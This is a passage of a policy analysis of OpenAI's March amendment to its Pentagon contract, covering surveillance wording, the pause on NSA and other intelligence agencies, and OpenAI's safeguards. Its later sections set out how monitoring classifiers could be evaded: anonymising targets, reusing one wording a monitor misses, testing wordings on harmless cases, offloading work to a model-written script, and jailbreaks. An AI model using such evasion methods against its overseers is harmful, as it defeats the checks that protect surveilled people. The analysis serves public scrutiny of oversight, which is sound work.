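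The clarifying clause records that the department *understands* the ban to cover purchased data, but does not state outright that the ban covers it. Carson imagines a general counsel who would argue that "This limitation prohibits" is stronger wording, so the drafters must have chosen the weaker wording for a reason.

The law-firm head agreed that the phrase adds little, but thought it might help OpenAI in court, because a contract depends on a meeting of minds. It could help a good deal if the Pentagon later claimed that the ban didn't cover location records from a broker, because OpenAI could produce the Pentagon's own statement that it did. thezvi also thinks the understanding is potentially enforceable now that it is in a contract.

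This phrase looks the least dangerous of those in dispute. It may explain why the Pentagon agreed to the clause. The department objects to private companies setting its limits, and this wording lets it say that it was only describing what it already believed. OpenAI could remove the doubt by asking for Carson's stronger wording.

### "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring"

The most consequential dispute is whether these words cover only gathering data or also searching data the Pentagon already holds. A language model reads, sorts and connects records already gathered, so a ban that covered only gathering would barely restrict its use.

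Carson argues that intelligence agencies take their definition of "surveillance" from FISA, and that the contract's citation of the act supports this reading. Under that definition, using a model to analyze purchased location and browsing records counts only as analysis of lawfully acquired data. He told The Intercept he doubted the Pentagon would consider it surveillance even if an OpenAI model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

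The statute partly supports him. FISA defines "electronic surveillance" but not "surveillance" on its own. govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives a definition covering four situations, which all involve acquiring information with a device, such as intercepting a known American's calls, tapping a cable inside the United States or planting a hidden microphone. Neither buying a file from a broker nor searching it afterwards clearly fits any of them. But OpenAI's contract uses the phrase "domestic surveillance", which does not appear in this definition, so a court would have to decide whether the parties meant to use FISA's definition.

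Other Pentagon terms are no more reassuring. A Defense Intelligence Agency law handbook, published in part by The Intercept (2014), warned staff that they could be "led astray" by the ordinary meanings of words in the Pentagon's rules on Americans' data. Under the old rules, for example, an agency had "collected" information only once it officially accepted it for use, so data could sit on its computers uncollected. Lawfare reported that a 2016 revision counted data as collected on receipt, which made the rules more protective. A Department of Defense signals-intelligence manual (2021) lists "querying", the Pentagon's term for searching stored data, separately from collection, processing and retention. The March clauses do not contain that term.

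The critics disagree about what the government calls surveillance. Laperruque says the term covers gathering information but not searching it. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post published on the blog Astral Codex Ten before the amendment, says nearly the reverse, that the government reserves "mass domestic surveillance" for searching its databases in bulk and describes building them as mere "gathering". FISA's definition favours Laperruque's reading, but the contract needed to define the word because specialists can hold opposite views of what it means.

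The best answer to Carson is the phrase "procurement or use" in the clarifying clause. Use happens after the Pentagon has obtained the data, so the clause seems to cover tracking or monitoring done with records already on file. Laperruque accepts that this looks encouraging. He also notes that the surveillance laws in the contract do not generally define "tracking" and "monitoring", so the Pentagon cannot borrow a narrow meaning from them as it can with "surveillance".

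Carson admits that these two words give his evil lawyer more trouble, but he has an argument ready. Both words imply persistence, he says, and tracking also needs somebody to track. A one-off search with no particular target would therefore be neither. Laperruque lists other uses that are hard to classify:

- following movements across the stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas";
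- building profiles of people who visited certain websites or message boards;
- running threat assessments when troops deploy to American cities.

He wonders whether the answer might depend on the output, so that working out where somebody has been counts as "tracking" but giving the same person a social score does not. *All Lawful Use* had raised a similar possibility, that an AI could read every message in a large database and score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

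A definition of the three words would settle the matter if it covered querying and analysing data, regardless of how the Pentagon obtained the data or how briefly it searched. The Atlantic asked OpenAI how the contract defined its terms but received no definitions.

### "Personal or identifiable information"

The Atlantic also warned that the Pentagon might not regard much of the data on sale as personal or identifiable. Brokers often sell phone locations labelled with an advertising identifier, a string of characters that apps use to recognise a phone, instead of a name. They may then describe the data as anonymous.

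But the clause covers "identifiable" information, which is broader than "identified". A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office almost certainly belongs to a particular person, and an AI model with access to an address list could probably work out who. The phone's location record is therefore identifiable in the ordinary sense of the word. Aggregated data, such as an hourly count of phones in a shopping centre, is not identifiable, and few people would want the ban to cover it. Records are harder to classify when a seller has removed the identifiers but a model could match them to people again. The contract could settle these cases by counting data as identifiable if the Pentagon or the model could reasonably link it to a person.

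The published clauses mention commercially acquired data but not free public data, such as posts the Pentagon copies from open social media accounts, although Axios described the amendment as referring to both. The clause introduces purchased data with "including", which makes it one example of what the ban covers, so the ban should also cover deliberate monitoring of an American through free posts. OpenAI would find that harder to prove, though, because the clauses do not name such posts.

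### "U.S. persons and nationals"

The main problem with this phrase is that it leaves out undocumented immigrants and people who are in the country legally but temporarily, such as students and workers on visas. Neither "U.S. person" nor "national" covers them. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, explains that "national" comes from immigration law and adds only a very small group to those whom "U.S. person" already covers, chiefly people born in American Samoa, who owe allegiance to the United States without being citizens.

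The lawyer found the combination "exceedingly strange" and thought it almost certainly reflected a wish to monitor undocumented immigrants. The text does not establish that motive. The February paragraph had already protected only "U.S. persons", and the surveillance statutes make much the same distinction, so the drafters may have copied that distinction and added nationals for completeness, with the same effect. OpenAI did not answer when The Atlantic asked whether the contract protected undocumented immigrants and nonpermanent residents.

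These people have some protection. The February paragraph requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which sometimes covers them, and it restricts domestic law enforcement. But the former CIA lawyer describes a system in which the Pentagon combines commercial databases with drone footage to profile every undocumented immigrant in the country. The March ban would not apply to the immigrants, but it might apply to their families, because many undocumented people live with citizens. A father's profile would probably show where his American children go to school. The Pentagon could call that information incidental, which would raise the dispute over "intentionally" again.

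A smaller uncertainty is whether the clauses protect an American living in Paris, because the word "domestic" appears in the ban but not in the clarification. If the clarification only explains the ban, the Pentagon could argue that surveillance in Paris is not domestic.

### Three cases under both versions

US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer and Quran app with 98 million users. Laperruque uses the purchase as a test and assumes, for illustration, that 1 per cent of the users, or 980,000 people, were American. Suppose the command now gives such data to an OpenAI model and asks which phones visited a militant's compound in Syria and where their owners live. A pause on use by the intelligence agencies would not obviously stop this, because the command is a military command.

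The February text probably allowed this search, because it has a foreign-intelligence purpose and a defined subject. Whether the March text allows it is arguable. The Pentagon would say that it was looking for militants and that any Americans were incidental. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon knew it was using Americans' data, since the file includes 980,000 of them, and that knowing is close to intending. Even then, the Pentagon has not clearly *tracked* those Americans, since the model reports only on phones that went to the compound. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if an analyst asked the model to pick out the American users, because that would be a deliberate search for Americans in purchased data.

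Carson's evil general counsel proposes running a single query on purchased records to find people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The February text would have done little to stop this if the Pentagon could state a foreign-intelligence purpose, such as looking for a foreign terrorist group's contacts, because one limited query would hardly count as "unconstrained monitoring".

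Whether the March text forbids the query is open to argument, but OpenAI would have the stronger case that it does. Most people would call it surveillance to list a mosque's visitors and check their travel plans. The clause covers the "use" of purchased data, and anyone who asks about a mosque in Oklahoma must expect most of the people listed to be Americans. Carson's lawyer would counter that the query names nobody, lasts a moment and intercepts nothing.

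The lawyer's reliance on FISA could also backfire. The act's definition of a United States person includes American corporations, and associations with a substantial number of American members, so a mosque in Tulsa may well qualify. If the contract uses FISA's meaning of "surveillance", it should use that definition too, and the query would then have a target, the mosque. The Pentagon's position would be weaker still if an analyst ran the same query every Friday, because that would be monitoring the mosque by Carson's own test.

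Suppose an analyst asks a model to track a named American citizen in Ohio through purchased phone records and report each week on where the citizen went and whom they met. The February text did not forbid even this, as long as the analyst had a foreign-intelligence purpose and followed internal rules.

The March text clearly bars deliberate, persistent tracking of a named American using commercially acquired, personally identifiable information. None of Carson's arguments about one-off searches applies to such tracking. To defend it, the Pentagon would have to rely on the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" and claim that the ban permits whatever the law permits, which would make the mention of purchased data pointless.

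The argument would be stronger if the citizen were a suspected spy and the FISA court had approved the surveillance. The published ban has no exception for court orders, so read literally, it stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to track an American even with a judge's permission. That is stricter than anything in FISA. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably doubt that the department meant to give up using the models for court-approved surveillance, and "consistent with applicable laws" is the only phrase in the two clauses that might still allow it.

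## How far does the pause on the NSA and other intelligence agencies reach?

The pause almost certainly covers the NSA and the Pentagon's three other stand-alone intelligence agencies. It probably does not cover military commands, many of which do intelligence work, and the published wording does not make clear whether it covers the intelligence branches of the armed services. The pause may also rest only on the Pentagon's word, because OpenAI has not published a contract clause that contains it.

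### One affirmation, two wordings

In a 2 March post that The Intercept quoted, Altman wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed that our services will not be used by Department of War intelligence agencies", and gave the NSA as an example. He added that serving those agencies "would require a follow-on modification to our contract". OpenAI used nearly the same first sentence on its web page but wrote that such services "would require a new agreement".

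A modification sounds easier than a new agreement because it changes an existing contract, and the two parties had just shown with the February agreement how fast they could do that. A new agreement suggests a separate negotiation, perhaps with its own terms on surveillance. Under either wording, OpenAI would have to sign something before NSA use could start.

That is reassuring only if the affirmation binds the Pentagon, and neither of the two published clauses mentions intelligence agencies. OpenAI quoted the clauses under the words "The new language reads" and stated the affirmation above them in its own words. Axios also reported the affirmation separately from the clauses, as something Altman had said on X. The Decoder wrote that the agencies were "explicitly barred" from using OpenAI's services, which is more than OpenAI had shown.

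Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, did not believe the contract contained the provision, because it would keep OpenAI's tools from analysts at the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency during the war against Iran. But OpenAI's models were not yet running on the Pentagon's classified networks under the new deal. That weakens Carson's argument, since the Pentagon was not giving up access it already had. The Pentagon did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

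If the affirmation is only an assurance that somebody gave in a call or an email, OpenAI might struggle to point to a broken contract term if NSA analysts began using the models. The February text lets "the Department of War" use the models for all lawful purposes, and the NSA is part of that department. OpenAI could complain that the Pentagon had gone back on its word, but to hold the Pentagon to the promise, it would also have to show that the person who made it had the authority to do so. In general, only an official with contracting authority can bind the US government.

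It is also possible that an unpublished part of the contract limits which offices may use the service. The Pentagon would then have been confirming an existing limit, and adding the NSA really would require a modification. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had said something like this before the amendment. thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* reprints an exchange on X in which Dave Kasten, who has worked in government contracting, asked her whether the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to search the Americans' messages that the NSA collects incidentally under Section 702. "No, this contract does not apply to NSA," she replied.

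Kasten found it hard to believe that OpenAI had managed to exclude the NSA altogether, because the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic's request to keep Claude away from commercial data. But Anthropic wanted to put a kind of data off limits to the whole department, while OpenAI's exclusion removes some users and leaves the rest of the Pentagon unaffected. The Pentagon may have minded OpenAI's exclusion less, particularly if the NSA could get its AI from another supplier.

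### A decision not to start

The public evidence points to a decision not to begin NSA use, although the words "pause" and "freeze" suggest that the NSA had to stop doing something.

Altman had said the classified system would take several months to set up. thezvi reported in early March that OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts but their models were not ready for classified networks. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, ChatGPT, unlike Claude, was not cleared for top secret work in February 2026, which would have ruled it out for much of what the NSA does.

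OpenAI had planned to work with intelligence agencies. In June 2025, Mulligan said she was working on four projects, one of which involved the intelligence community (The Washington Times, 2025). The March announcement probably interrupted plans, but she gave few details, so it is hard to say how advanced they were.

Spy agencies could, however, also buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which sells it on its own cloud, Azure. In 2024 Microsoft launched a version for US intelligence agencies such as the CIA, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and cut off from the internet, according to *Microsoft creates a generative AI service for U.S. spy agencies*. The following year Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI Service was authorised for the government's Top Secret cloud. This is consistent with Semafor's reporting, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product and the Azure service is Microsoft's.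 The NSA could therefore have used the Azure service without a contract with OpenAI, but this does not show that it did.

The pause may not cover use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure. The Pentagon's affirmation, as OpenAI reported it, concerns "our services", and Microsoft has said that the Azure service is "subject to Microsoft terms of service", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, which relays a report in Wired. Several OpenAI employees said that the Pentagon used the company's models through Azure in 2023, when OpenAI's rules still prohibited military use, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Microsoft declined to confirm this. If OpenAI's rules did not apply to Azure then, a promise about OpenAI's services may not apply to it now. OpenAI could clarify this by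 stating whether "our services" includes its models when another company sells them.

The NSA still had access to advanced AI despite the pause. In April, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Why OpenAI's staff wanted to wait

OpenAI's Boaz Barak gave the fullest defence of the pause in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026). He wrote that he was glad about the new surveillance wording and "even happier" that OpenAI would not work with agencies such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) "for the time being". He argued that it was best to start with easier cases because those agencies do the most sensitive work. Altman had also said that OpenAI would deploy gradually and begin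 with the least risky and most familiar uses.

Barak also wrote that OpenAI's leadership had committed to publicly announcing any change in its position on intelligence agencies. Without such an announcement, the public might never hear of a contract with the NSA. But Barak said his post did not represent OpenAI, and the company did not include the commitment in its own update of 2 March.

In a comment on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader said that mass surveillance might look like innocuous data analysis to anyone who saw only the individual requests. Barak agreed that the problem was real and said it was another reason to be happy about the pause, since in the intelligence agencies the two "might be harder to tell apart". For example, an NSA analyst might ask a model to match a phone number with a name and a list of contacts. That is ordinary work if the phone belongs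 to a foreign officer and may be forbidden if it belongs to someone in Ohio, but the model could receive much the same request in both cases. Such a request would stand out in an office that mostly plans fuel deliveries.

The pause was also the only part of the March announcement that made a difference to foreigners whose messages the NSA reads, because the new clauses don't cover them. Barak said it somewhat eased his worry that the deal did not rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries. Altman had been uneasy too. When asked on X which of OpenAI's principles had been hardest to reconcile with the Pentagon's requirements, he named surveillance outside the United States. He wrote that he accepted that the military would do some of it, "but I still don't like it".

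Noam Brown had a more demanding reason for delay. In a post quoted by TechRadar, he said the original wording had troubled him because of "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance". He worried less that the Pentagon would break the law than that the law allows too much, a problem that a contract requiring the Pentagon to obey the law cannot fix. He backed the new wording, but still wanted the issue to go through democratic processes before the intelligence agencies got access. According to The Decoder, he also warned that it could slowly become normal for major policy decisions to bypass democratic oversight, and said he would get more involved in policy at OpenAI.

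Mulligan sounded much keener than Altman to begin working with the NSA. The Intercept reported that she told someone on X she "would want to work with NSA" given suitable safeguards, but she did not specify them. Altman wrote that the technology was not ready for many uses and that OpenAI did not yet fully understand what safe deployment would require, so the company would work this out with the Pentagon step by step.

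Brown's condition for ending the pause would probably require Congress to act, and Barak's would require experience with easier work first. Mulligan's and Altman's would depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards. The affirmation, as published, contains none of these conditions. OpenAI and the Pentagon could lift the pause by signing a document, whether or not Congress had acted.

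### From "Title 50 work" to "intelligence agencies"

OpenAI first described this limit differently. Mulligan told Brown, a colleague, that the contract did not cover Title 50 intelligence work, and Brown repeated this in a post that Nolan reported. That test depends on the legal authority for a task, while the March affirmation depends on which organisation uses the model, and the two tests give different results.

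The DIA works under both Title 50 and Title 10, and scholars find the line between them blurry because the same analysis of foreign data can fall on either side. So even if the contract had excluded all Title 50 work, Nolan pointed out, the DIA might still have used OpenAI's models on commercial data by treating the job as Title 10 work. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said such an exclusion would narrow the permitted uses, but "that doesn't solve the problem."

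The gap was serious because the DIA is the agency that bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant. One person thezvi quoted noted that excluding the NSA would not help either, since the DIA is not part of it. The March wording appears to close the gap, because the DIA is an intelligence agency whichever title its analysts work under. Barak and Laperruque both took the pause to include it.

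A restriction based on agencies misses intelligence work done elsewhere. An intelligence officer at a regional military headquarters may study the same phone records as a DIA analyst, with the same software and for a similar purpose. If the contract also excludes Title 50 work, OpenAI could at least ask which authority the officer was using. If it excludes only the agencies, the officer's work is allowed. OpenAI did not repeat the Title 50 claim in its March update, so it is unclear whether that limit still exists, or ever did.

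The published contract text suggests that the Pentagon expects to use the models for some intelligence work. The February paragraph on surveillance opens with "For intelligence activities" and requires compliance with FISA and Executive Order 12333. This wording would be strange in a contract that ruled out all intelligence work, but it is consistent with one that excludes the intelligence agencies and still lets other parts of the Pentagon use the models for intelligence.

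### Who is inside the boundary?

The military's own intelligence staffs fall between the clearest cases at either end. They include the staffs of the *combatant commands*, the joint headquarters that run operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as cyberwarfare.

| Who would use the models | Does the pause apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | OpenAI names it |
| DIA | Almost certainly | It is a Pentagon intelligence agency, and Barak names it |
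| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and National Reconnaissance Office | Very probably | They are Pentagon intelligence agencies too, though OpenAI does not name them |
| Intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and other services | Unclear | Intelligence is their whole job, but they belong to a service and may not count as "agencies" |
| Combatant commands and their intelligence staffs | Probably not | They are military commands |
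| Joint task forces that include agency staff | Unclear | The published wording does not deal with shared teams |
| CIA, FBI and Department of Homeland Security | No | They are outside the Pentagon, and the contract never covered them |

Laperruque called the exclusion "a meaningful one", given how much data the agencies buy and the NSA's record of dragnet surveillance, but he asked how it would work inside a joint task force. For example, an NSA analyst on a team looking for a militant network could suggest a question to an Army officer who has an OpenAI account, and the officer could type it in. On a literal reading, the NSA would not have used the service, even though it got the answer it wanted.

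He also asked whether anything would stop an intelligence agency from having another Pentagon office run a task for it. For example, the DIA could send Special Operations Command a purchased file of phone locations and ask for a list of everyone who visited a certain port. If the command ran the file through an OpenAI model and sent back the list, the pause might not apply. The surveillance ban would still apply because it covers any use of the models, but it protects only Americans, and the uncertainties about intent remain. The contract could fix most of this by barring use "by or on behalf of" the intelligence agencies and applying the bar to their staff wherever they work.

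The pause would not stop the agencies' data from reaching OpenAI's models. The NSA regularly supplies intelligence to military commanders, and the published wording does not prevent a commander's staff from asking a model to summarise an NSA report. The Pentagon would probably want this use, and it is much less worrying than giving the model access to the NSA's databases. But the pause limits only who may use the service, and people who hear that OpenAI does not work with the NSA may assume that it covers the NSA's data too.

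Read literally, the promise that the agencies will not use OpenAI's services covers even routine office work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil, the version that reached GenAI.mil in August, is for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI counted 3 million users on the platform. The Intercept puts the Pentagon's workforce at over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians, so those users seem to be almost everyone, presumably including people at the NSA. An NSA employee who uses ChatGPT Mil to tidy up a purchasing form breaks the promise as worded, because it has no exception for paperwork. Few people would mind, and OpenAI may have meant only the classified deployment.

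Testing is another possible exception. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August, though he did not say which companies were taking part. If OpenAI gave the NSA a model to test for dangerous abilities, the agency would have access to it without using it for intelligence. That seems compatible with the purpose of the pause, but it would be awkward if the NSA later used the same access for both testing and intelligence work.

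Barak wrote that the contract had "nothing to do with" domestic agencies such as the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Mulligan told Kasten that the FBI was not a party to it. These agencies are outside the Pentagon and cannot use this contract, but it does not commit OpenAI to refusing them contracts of their own. The same is true of the CIA.

### Does the Cyber Command contract contradict the pause?

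When OpenAI announced the pause, it already had an active $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" with US Cyber Command, whose commander also runs the NSA. Poulson, who drew attention to this overlap, called the award OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government.

The contract does not contradict the pause as OpenAI worded it. Cyber Command is a military command whose operations come under Title 10, so it would be outside both the March exclusion and the earlier Title 50 one. Poulson reports that it carried out cyberattacks on Iranian communications to prepare the way for the first strikes in the war with Iran. That is a military operation, whereas intercepting those communications to learn Iran's plans would be typical NSA work. There is no sign that the attacks involved OpenAI's tools, and Barak wrote in March that his company was not helping with the war.

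The procurement record's description, "AI platform training", most naturally means teaching people to use an AI platform, but it isn't enough to establish what Cyber Command's staff did with the platform afterwards.

The contract is harder to reconcile with the impression the pause gave, that OpenAI was keeping its distance from the NSA. Some people work for both the NSA and Cyber Command. Kasten asked Mulligan whether these people would have access to OpenAI's models, and thezvi's account of the exchange contains no answer. Someone with both jobs could receive OpenAI's training at Cyber Command and use it at the NSA. Learning to write better prompts would matter little, but an account that worked in both jobs would defeat the pause.

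Poulson does not report that this happened, and showing a breach would require evidence that it did. He asked OpenAI what ethical limits it set on US wiretapping of non-Americans, and whether it had acted to manage a possible conflict of interest over Paul Nakasone, the board member who used to lead both organisations. OpenAI did not respond.

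## What stayed in place, and could OpenAI detect or stop a breach?

The March amendment changed only the surveillance terms. The Pentagon may still use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the limits on weapons and policing still depend on existing law and policy, and no published clause stops the Pentagon from using the models to spy on foreigners abroad. OpenAI relies mainly on technical safeguards to catch violations. These would probably catch careless abuse but could miss abuse that resembles ordinary intelligence work. OpenAI's legal remedies would probably come too late to prevent that abuse.

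### The terms that did not change

The contract still begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to "operational requirements" and established "safety and oversight protocols". An Army planner can have a model schedule fuel deliveries or compare bombing targets without asking OpenAI for approval. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the February text did not give OpenAI the free-standing right Anthropic had wanted, to forbid an otherwise lawful use. The March ban may be an exception, depending on how one reads its opening words.

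Jeremy Lewin, a senior official in the Trump administration, defended this arrangement in a post that thezvi reprinted. He argued that a contract citing existing laws leaves hard questions to the democratic system, whereas Anthropic's terms would have left them to "a single unaccountable CEO".

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract's clause is narrower. It forbids the models to "independently direct" such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, pointed out that Defense Secretary Hegseth can change the directive at will, and OpenAI's Leo Gao said that it basically lets the Pentagon decide when such weapons are ready. The contract also requires AI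 in these systems to pass rigorous testing first.

The clause also doesn't cover models that only advise, such as one that ranks targets for an officer to approve, because they don't direct anything independently. OpenAI's Boaz Barak thinks the company's models may eventually do this work, but wants very extensive testing first. The red line on high-stakes automated decisions has a similar gap, because the contract covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same authorities.

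The domestic law-enforcement clause bars police work except where the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit it. The exceptions are large because the Act does not apply where the Constitution or Congress has authorised the use of troops. Congress has done so in the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to suppress unrest and enforce federal law. If the president invoked that law during protests in Chicago, the clause would probably let soldiers use an OpenAI model to plan patrols and draft arrest reports. Dave Kasten asked whether it would also let them go after peaceful protesters whom the FBI director had linked to Antifa. The March ban has no stated exception for policing, so it should now prevent soldiers from using a model to track those protesters, or at least the U.S. persons among them. The Pentagon might argue that the words "consistent with applicable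 laws" create such an exception.

Foreigners abroad have the least protection. Intelligence work on them must comply with Executive Order 12333 and have a defined foreign-intelligence purpose, but an officer at a regional command could meet both conditions and still ask a model to sort a million intercepted messages from a foreign city. At the staff meeting on 27 February, before OpenAI signed, its leaders acknowledged the argument that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without surveillance abroad, according to Goldman, and someone mentioned reports that China was already using AI against dissidents overseas. Barak considers domestic surveillance the greater danger because a government has unique power over its own citizens and residents. That explains why OpenAI would negotiate the domestic ban first, but it leaves foreigners abroad with only the general rules.

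### What OpenAI could see on a classified network

OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This was partly a plan at the time of the deal, since Fortune (2026) described the technical systems as ones OpenAI intended to build.

The first safeguard is cloud-only deployment, which means the models run on central servers and not on "edge" devices such as drones and aircraft. Requests therefore pass through OpenAI's safeguards, which the company can update without recalling equipment from the field. Cloud-only deployment is also a practical obstacle to autonomous weapons. Barak thinks a large cloud model was never likely to fly a killer drone, because the main attraction of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. A cloud model could still choose the targets and send the list to drones that navigate on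 their own.

Cloud deployment does much less to prevent surveillance, because central servers are well suited to searching large databases. OpenAI's system also receives only what users send to it, not information about how the Pentagon obtained a file or what an analyst does with the answer. Here the servers would be part of a classified cloud, where thezvi expects OpenAI to have little control or visibility.

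An OpenAI employee who posts as roon went further, writing that no contract term or safety guardrail "on earth" could protect a company from a customer with secret courts and complete secrecy about the origin of its data. The post also mentioned retention, meaning how long the provider keeps a customer's requests. If OpenAI cannot keep them, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later look for a pattern across thousands. OpenAI has not published the contract's terms on retention.

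The second safeguard is the safety stack. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and it runs classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. It has promised not to supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models. A classifier could easily flag an analyst's request for a weekly report on a named senator's movements. The same request would be harder to detect if the analyst replaced the senator's name with "device 4471".

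Barak's own post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, gives an example of how a model can miss the context. He imagines that AI agents have replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and that its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent sees only one taxpayer and one plausible order, so it may have no way of knowing that the targets were chosen for political reasons. A human auditor who reads the news may work it out. A user can also try a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, and thezvi notes that nobody has a robust defence against these.

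The third safeguard is OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". They could learn things that no classifier could detect, such as why an office wants a certain tool or that a commander has become impatient with refusals. But a clearance does not give access to every secret programme, and only a small number of these engineers could examine requests.

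Judging from the released paperwork, the main job of OpenAI's engineers seems to be helping government employees set up and use the system. A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, gives them this role and allows them to work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there would see more than one in San Francisco, but would also depend on the goodwill of the people whose conduct might need reporting. The document's "System Oversight" section might explain who checks what, but the government redacted all of it.

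Kasten also asked what OpenAI would do if a classifier flagged what looked like illegal surveillance. The evidence would be classified, so an engineer could not simply post it on X. Kasten asked whether OpenAI planned to go to the Pentagon's inspector general, to Congress, or to the press at the risk of arrest. OpenAI's published account of the agreement does not describe a reporting procedure.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier with similar safeguards may not know how the military has used its model. According to thezvi's later post, Anthropic already had refusals, classifiers and its own engineers on classified networks, so OpenAI's safeguards were less novel than its announcement suggested. Yet when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, one of the most heavily scrutinised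 strikes of the war, he did not know. The comparison is imperfect because the military used Claude partly through Palantir, a defence software company, while OpenAI says it will run its own safety stack.

### Does mass surveillance give itself away?

Barak accepts that no safety stack is perfect. But he argues that a safeguard "does not need to be perfect to prevent" mass surveillance, which involves so many people that an abuser would have to get past the safeguard repeatedly.

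The arithmetic supports him, at least at first. Suppose a monitor catches only 1 abusive query in 100. If its misses are independent, the probability that it misses all of 500 abusive queries is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. So it has about a 99.3 per cent chance of catching at least one, and on average it catches five.

The weak point is the assumption that the monitor's misses are independent. Someone who wants to check 500 people would probably write one question and have a script insert each name. If the monitor misses the first query because of its wording, it will probably miss the others for the same reason.

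Suppose there are ten equally likely ways to word the request. The monitor misses every query in nine of those wordings and catches 1 query in 10 in the tenth. On average, it still catches 1 query in 100. But an analyst who sticks to one wording now has a nine in ten chance of going undetected, no matter how many names the script runs through. Testing several wordings on harmless cases first could improve those odds.

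| Situation, with the same average catch rate of 1 in 100 | Abusive queries | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 500 | 99.3% |
| Monitor is blind to nine wordings in ten, and the analyst uses one | 500 | About 10% |
| Queries are so alike that the monitor catches all or none | 500 | 1% |
| Analyst tracks one person, and misses are independent | 10 | 9.6% |

The last row matters because the March ban covers surveillance of one American as well as of millions. Barak's argument is about mass surveillance, so it has little bearing on a commander obsessed with a single journalist.

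Large-scale surveillance may not need many queries either. An analyst could ask a model to write a short program that matches two lists by phone number, which is a routine request, and then run it on the Pentagon's own computers against records on every phone in Ohio. OpenAI's monitor would have recorded only one harmless-looking coding request.

Abuse can also be hard to identify when it looks like lawful foreign-intelligence work. Suppose the 500 abusive queries are mixed in with 100,000 lawful ones, and the monitor correctly flags five of the abusive queries but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the lawful ones, or about 100. A reviewer could read all 105 in a day or two, but might not be able to tell which five are abusive. Suppose one flagged query is about whom the owner of a certain phone met last week. To judge it, the reviewer needs to know whether the owner is American, how the Pentagon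 got the records and what the inquiry is for, and that information may be in a programme the reviewer has no permission to see. If the monitor flags lawful queries as often as abusive ones, a flagged query is no more likely to be abusive than any other.

OpenAI could reduce these problems by monitoring each account for patterns, such as the same question asked about hundreds of different people. thezvi thinks OpenAI would have to do this, because an analyst could otherwise present one case at a time and clear the model's memory in between. The alternative is a model that refuses so broadly that it is useless for much legitimate work. Monitoring would also require OpenAI to keep records of use, and the question about retention is still unanswered.

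Barak's argument is stronger as a point about deterrence. Pentagon officials would not know which queries OpenAI can catch, and even a 10 per cent chance of exposure might deter someone who fears a scandal. A large programme also involves many people, any of whom might talk. thezvi suspects that the Pentagon bargained so hard over Anthropic's wording, instead of agreeing to the terms and quietly breaking them, because use of Claude on that scale would have leaked. Barak said it was too soon to say whether the safeguards would be sufficient. He was confident that researchers could learn to measure and reduce the risk given enough time, but "less confident that time will be sufficient".

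### If a safeguard blocks a lawful use

Even if the monitor works and the model refuses a request, Pentagon lawyers may say the request was legal. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator, raised this problem with Sam Altman on X during the weekend of the deal. He argued that if the contract allows all lawful purposes, OpenAI is in breach whenever its safety stack blocks one of them. But a stack that never blocks a lawful use cannot protect a red line stricter than the law.

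Altman replied that OpenAI decides what system to build, that the Pentagon may then use that system within the law, and that the Pentagon supports this approach. He had told staff on 27 February that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task that the model refused. On this view, "all lawful purposes" covers only the lawful tasks that the delivered system will perform.

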